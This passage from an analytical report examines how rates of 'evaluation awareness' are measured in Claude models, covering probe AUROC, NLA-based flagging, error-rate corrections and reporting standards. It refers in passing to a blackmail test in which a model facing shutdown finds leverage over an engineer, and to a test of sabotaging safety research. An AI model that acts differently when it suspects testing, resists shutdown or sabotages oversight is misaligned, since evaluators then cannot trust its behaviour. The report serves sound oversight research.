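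The study compares how well a probe separates two fixed groups of prompts, not how often each model suspects a test. Suppose half the prompts are tests, and a perfect probe gives a score of one when a model suspects a test and zero otherwise. One model suspects a test on 40% of the test prompts and none of the others. A second suspects one on 70% of the test prompts and 30% of the others. The probe's AUROC is 0.70 for both models, but the first suspects a test on 20% of all prompts and the second on 50%.

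Several choices in the study also affect the comparison:

- It selected the best layer using the same prompts that it used to report the result. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score.
- Distance from 0.5 treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7, although a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 tends to rank the prompts the wrong way round.
- It left out the Qwen models, which did not show the increase with size, because of unusual patterns that might reflect earlier exposure to evaluation data.
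- For one model, the developer's standard chat format gave a much higher AUROC than two alternatives.

It also chose each probe's threshold by maximising J on those 400 prompts, so error rates measured on the same prompts would probably be too low. Noël's word-only classifier separated these prompts almost perfectly, so larger models may score higher partly because they represent differences in wording more clearly. The scaling result is evidence that the source of these prompts becomes easier to read in larger models, at least in the four families included, but it doesn't show that larger models suspect tests more often.

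*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares how often models write that they may be in an evaluation. The rate roughly doubled from OLMo-3-Think to OLMo-3.1-Think, both 32-billion-parameter models. The later model had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, but the training data and earlier stages were the same, so the extra training is a likely cause of the increase.

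However, the rate that doubled is the rate of written suspicion. If false alarms are negligible, this rate is the share of responses in which the model suspects a test multiplied by the share of those in which it writes this down. The extra training could have made the model more suspicious, more likely to write down its suspicion, or both. To tell which, researchers would need to measure how often each model suspects a test without mentioning it, for example with the type-hint experiment.

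## A worked case: evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic published rates of evaluation awareness for Claude Opus 4.6, one of its large models. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of bug fixes in real software), 16% on the destructive-coding test, and under 1% on ordinary claude.ai chats. In the destructive-coding transcripts, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so someone reading only its text would have put that rate at zero.

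These figures are apparent prevalences. The study behind them gives enough detail to work out how far they could be from the true ones.

### How a transcript gets flagged

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, in any turn, leaving out the commands it sends to other software.
2. Use an NLA to translate the activation at each token into text, called an explanation.
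3. Have an AI grader decide whether each explanation expresses awareness of being evaluated.
4. Flag the transcript if the grader says yes to at least one of the 50.

The grader had to separate explanations that refer to a test from ones that only describe the task's format or subject. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but not a remark about an Indian chemistry exam format. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

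That SWE-bench remark may not show awareness. The model could have recognized that a task looks like a SWE-bench problem without concluding anything about its own situation. If so, the count partly measures format recognition.

As a control, the researchers applied the procedure to 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The procedure flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor and report rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

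### Correcting the 26%

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires a false-positive rate and a sensitivity for whole transcripts. Two of the 50 controls were flagged, so the estimated false-positive rate is 4% (exact 95% interval 0.5% to 13.7%). Nobody has measured the sensitivity. The table shows the corrected rates under several assumptions, taking the claude.ai figure as 1%.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | SWE-bench Verified | Destructive coding | claude.ai |
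|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 26% | 16% | 1% |
| 4% | 100% | 23% | 13% | −3% |
| 4% | 50% | 48% | 26% | −7% |
| 13.7% | 100% | 14% | 3% | −15% |
| 13.7% | 50% | 34% | 6% | −35% |

The corrected SWE-bench rate ranges from 14% to 48%. Lower sensitivities would raise it further, to 85% with a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 4%. The destructive-coding result is more fragile, because it nearly disappears at the highest plausible false-positive rate.

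Sensitivity is a bigger source of uncertainty here than the false-positive rate, which usually matters most when a state is rare. Halving the sensitivity adds 25 percentage points to the SWE-bench estimate, while raising the false-positive rate from 4% to 13.7% removes only 9. The false-positive rate is also easier to estimate precisely. About 280 representative non-cases would reduce its contribution to the margin of error to about 3 points, even if the sensitivity were only 50%.

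The table leaves out sampling error in the 26% itself. If that figure came from 50 transcripts, its exact 95% interval would run from about 15% to 40%. With 500 transcripts, it would run from about 22% to 30%.

### Why 4% doesn't fit every population

The negative numbers in the last column mean that a 4% false-positive rate can't be right for claude.ai unless the sample was very small. At that rate, 300 chats would produce about 12 false alarms, and the chance of seeing fewer than three would be about 1 in 2,000. With only 50 chats, the chance of seeing none would be 13%.

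The difference is probably due to what people talk about. Staff at an AI company often discuss how to design evaluations, but few people on claude.ai do. The 4% is therefore the rate for one mix of conversations and shouldn't be subtracted from the rate for another.

SWE-bench problems aren't about designing evaluations either. The procedure flagged none of the other 48 controls, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate on such transcripts is at most about 6%. If it also detects every true case, the SWE-bench estimate would be between 21% and 26%.

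However, SWE-bench could cause false alarms of its own. The model that writes the explanations began as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, so it may have learned a lot about the benchmark. An activation might encode only that the task is a bug in Django, a popular web framework, and the NLA might add "swebench" by association. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that an NLA could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Recent bug reports from the same software projects would be a better control, provided nobody has put those reports into a benchmark.

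False alarms of this kind could also account for the gap between SWE-bench and the destructive-coding test. If the false-positive rate were 15% on SWE-bench and 4% on the destructive-coding test, and the sensitivity were 100% on both, the true rates would both be about 13%. The gap between SWE-bench and claude.ai is much harder to explain this way, because false alarms would have to occur on about a quarter of SWE-bench transcripts.

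### What 97% agreement measures

The 97% agreement is for single explanations, not whole transcripts, and each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of the explanations from transcripts in which the model suspected nothing, and those errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%, of those transcripts.

The procedure flagged only 4% of the control transcripts. If errors are independent, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% per explanation. But errors may cluster, since a conversation about designing evaluations could easily produce many flagged explanations. In that case, the rate per explanation could be as high as 4%, and the procedure would still flag no more transcripts. The hand-graded sample of 186 explanations was too small to measure a rate of 0.08%, because it would contain only 0.15 false alarms on average.

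The agreement figure also doesn't measure whether the explanations are true. The researchers and the grader read the same text, so they would have agreed that it expressed a suspicion of being tested even if the NLA had fabricated that suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations against the text the model had read and found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than isolated ones. These checks covered only claims about the text, since nobody can check claims about the model's thinking in the same way.

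The researchers give more weight to repeated claims when they read explanations themselves, but the counting rule flags a transcript on a single mention. Requiring two flagged explanations would remove most isolated false alarms but miss more cases. If the suspicion were present on 1% of tokens, the chance of detecting it would fall from 39% to 9%.

### Suspicion that the sample misses

One of the 16 evaluations shows directly that the NLA procedure misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use against him. The model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more of these transcripts than the procedure flagged.

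Sampling is part of the problem, because the responses run to several thousand tokens and the written suspicion takes up only a small part of them. If the state is present on a share q of the tokens, a sample of n tokens has a 1 − (1 − q)^n chance of including at least one token where it is present.

| Share of tokens with the state | Chance with 50 tokens | Chance with 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
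| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

These percentages assume that the NLA and the grader always detect the state at tokens where it is present, so they are upper limits on sensitivity, apart from false alarms in transcripts where the state is present at other tokens. In the blackmail transcripts, even tokens next to the written suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it. Reading more tokens would therefore recover only some of the missed cases.

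Reading 300 activations per transcript would also take a lot of compute, since at about 500 tokens per explanation it comes to about 150,000 tokens. If false alarms were independent at 0.08% per explanation, the any-explanation rule would flag 22% of clean transcripts instead of 4%.

An earlier measurement of the same model on the same test gave a very different result. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model's pre-release testing, reports "very high rates" of unwritten evaluation awareness. Anthropic also sampled 50 tokens for this measurement and flagged a transcript if any of them showed awareness, but it used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about an activation, instead of an NLA.

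At least one of the two instruments must have been badly wrong about how often evaluation awareness occurred. The oracle may have overestimated it, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that an oracle can make up an answer based on the question. The NLA may have underestimated it, because it describes whatever helps to reconstruct the activation and can leave out a suspicion that contributes little. The two measurements also used different grading setups, which may explain part of the difference.

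### Three checks on direction

To test the measure without ground truth, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect the model's evaluation awareness and checked whether the measured rate changed as expected.

- Evaluation against deployment. Rates were generally higher on evaluations than on real use.
- Steering. The researchers added a direction to the model's activations that they had computed from a prompt about being tested and a matched prompt about something else. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
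- Realistic rewrites. Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

Together these results are good evidence that the measure responds to something connected with evaluation awareness, even when the model doesn't write about it. But each result has an alternative explanation. Steering adds test-related content to the activations that the NLA translates, so the NLA's explanations might change even if the model's beliefs didn't. Rewriting a prompt removes the benchmark's format along with the reason for suspicion.

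The checks also provide little evidence about the level of prevalence. If a detector's error rates stay the same, its flag rate rises with true prevalence whenever J is positive, however small J is. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would pass all three checks, and so would one with a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A flag rate of 26% would mean a true prevalence of 27% with the first detector and 86% with the second.

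A later system card shows that such checks guarantee little. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with an NLA, with linear probes, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the transcript came from a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real use and were higher for scenarios that another model rated as more suspicious. But they correlated only weakly with one another across transcripts. The card suggests that they may capture different kinds of evaluation awareness, or that some or all of them are noisy or biased.

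The methods even gave conflicting results on whether realistic tests had worked. In audits built from real Claude Code sessions, the probe scores were about the same as in actual use, but the NLA and the follow-up question showed markedly more awareness.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and say that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate absolute levels. The company's public summary is less cautious about SWE-bench, saying that NLAs "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of problems, though it warns elsewhere that explanations can be wrong.

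### Other published rates

Anthropic reported a more detailed breakdown in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. It assessed each turn from only one token, the colon just before the model's response. After removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring, it found awareness in 7.6% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and no signs in 83.0%. These figures include awareness that the model stated in its written output.

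The rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per conversation or per full investigation, which can contain many conversations. Unwritten awareness appeared in about 29% of conversations and in more than half of investigations. Some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test, which may have inflated the investigation figure.

The breakdown also gives a rough idea of how many cases the NLA missed. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, splits the 7.6% into 6.5% with only unwritten awareness, 0.8% with only written awareness and 0.3% with both. Written awareness thus appeared in 1.1% of turns, and the NLA caught about 27% of those (0.3/1.1). If it caught the same share of unwritten cases, and its false-positive rate was the 0.3% found in control turns, the true prevalence would be about 24%.

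That estimate is crude because written and unwritten suspicion may not be equally easy to detect, and the model might start to suspect a test only after the token the NLA read. But the calculation shows why reports should give the overlap between two measures as well as the total.

The Claude Opus 4.6 card also estimates that a sparse feature for panic and anxiety was active "in a non-spurious context" in about 0.5% of training episodes. At a rate that low, the result could depend mostly on the method for excluding spurious activity, which the card doesn't describe alongside the figure.

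The Claude Mythos 5 card examines grader awareness, in which a model represents how its work will be scored during training. It again uses 50 tokens and an NLA, but also has another AI grader review the flagged explanations in context, along with a summary of the task and transcript. A review like this might have dismissed the two Claude Code conversations about designing evaluations, but it can't recover transcripts in which the NLA found nothing.

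| Model and state | What was counted | Published rate | Evidence on false alarms | Evidence on missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, evaluation awareness (NLA) | Transcripts, any of 50 tokens | 26%, 16% and under 1% | 2 of 50 controls | Undercount on the blackmail test |
| Opus 4.6, evaluation awareness (oracle) | Transcripts, any of 50 tokens | "Very high" on one test | Rate fell under steering | None |
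| Opus 4.6, panic and anxiety | Training episodes | About 0.5% | Spurious cases excluded | None |
| Mythos Preview, evaluation awareness | Turns, one token each | 7.6%, plus 9.4% ambiguous | 7 of about 2,700 control turns | Overlap with written awareness |
| Mythos 5, evaluation awareness | Share of 300 tokens | Shown in charts | Comparison with real use | Weak agreement with other measures |
| Mythos 5, grader awareness | Training episodes, 50 tokens and a review | Shown in charts | Review and comparison with probes | None |

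None of these rates comes with a measured sensitivity, and the differences in unit make most of them impossible to compare directly.

Even rates of written suspicion depend heavily on the test, so a single figure for a model's evaluation awareness would hide the variation. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes results from UK AISI on whether the model would sabotage safety research. The model wrote that it suspected an evaluation 26.3% of the time in the main test, but 1.2% of the time when it had to continue a sabotage attempt that the testers had begun.

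Some reports don't estimate a rate. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes an AI investigator that used an NLA to examine transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. It grouped the findings into patterns, such as the model suspecting a test, never mentioning it and behaving well anyway. This is a reasonable way to find behaviours worth studying, but because the transcripts were preselected, counting the patterns in them wouldn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

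### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret or correct a published rate:

- The target state, with borderline examples. For evaluation awareness, the report should say whether recognising a benchmark's format counts.
- The population, including how the researchers chose the transcripts and which ones they excluded.
- The unit, the number and position of the tokens read, and the rule for combining them.
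- The exact versions of the model, detector and grader, the grader's instructions, and any threshold, with a note on whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results.
- The number of units flagged and the total, for every population, so that readers can calculate intervals.
- The false-positive rate for the same unit, with its counts, measured on non-cases that resemble the population. For SWE-bench, these would include ordinary bug reports.
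- The sensitivity for the same unit, measured on faint and brief cases as well as obvious ones. If nobody can measure it, the report should give a plausible range and the reasons for it.
- The overlap with at least one other kind of evidence, as a two-by-two table.
- The corrected estimate with an interval that includes uncertainty in the error rates, or a range if the error rates are only roughly known.
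- For any comparison between tests or models, evidence that the error rates are similar, or separate error rates for each.
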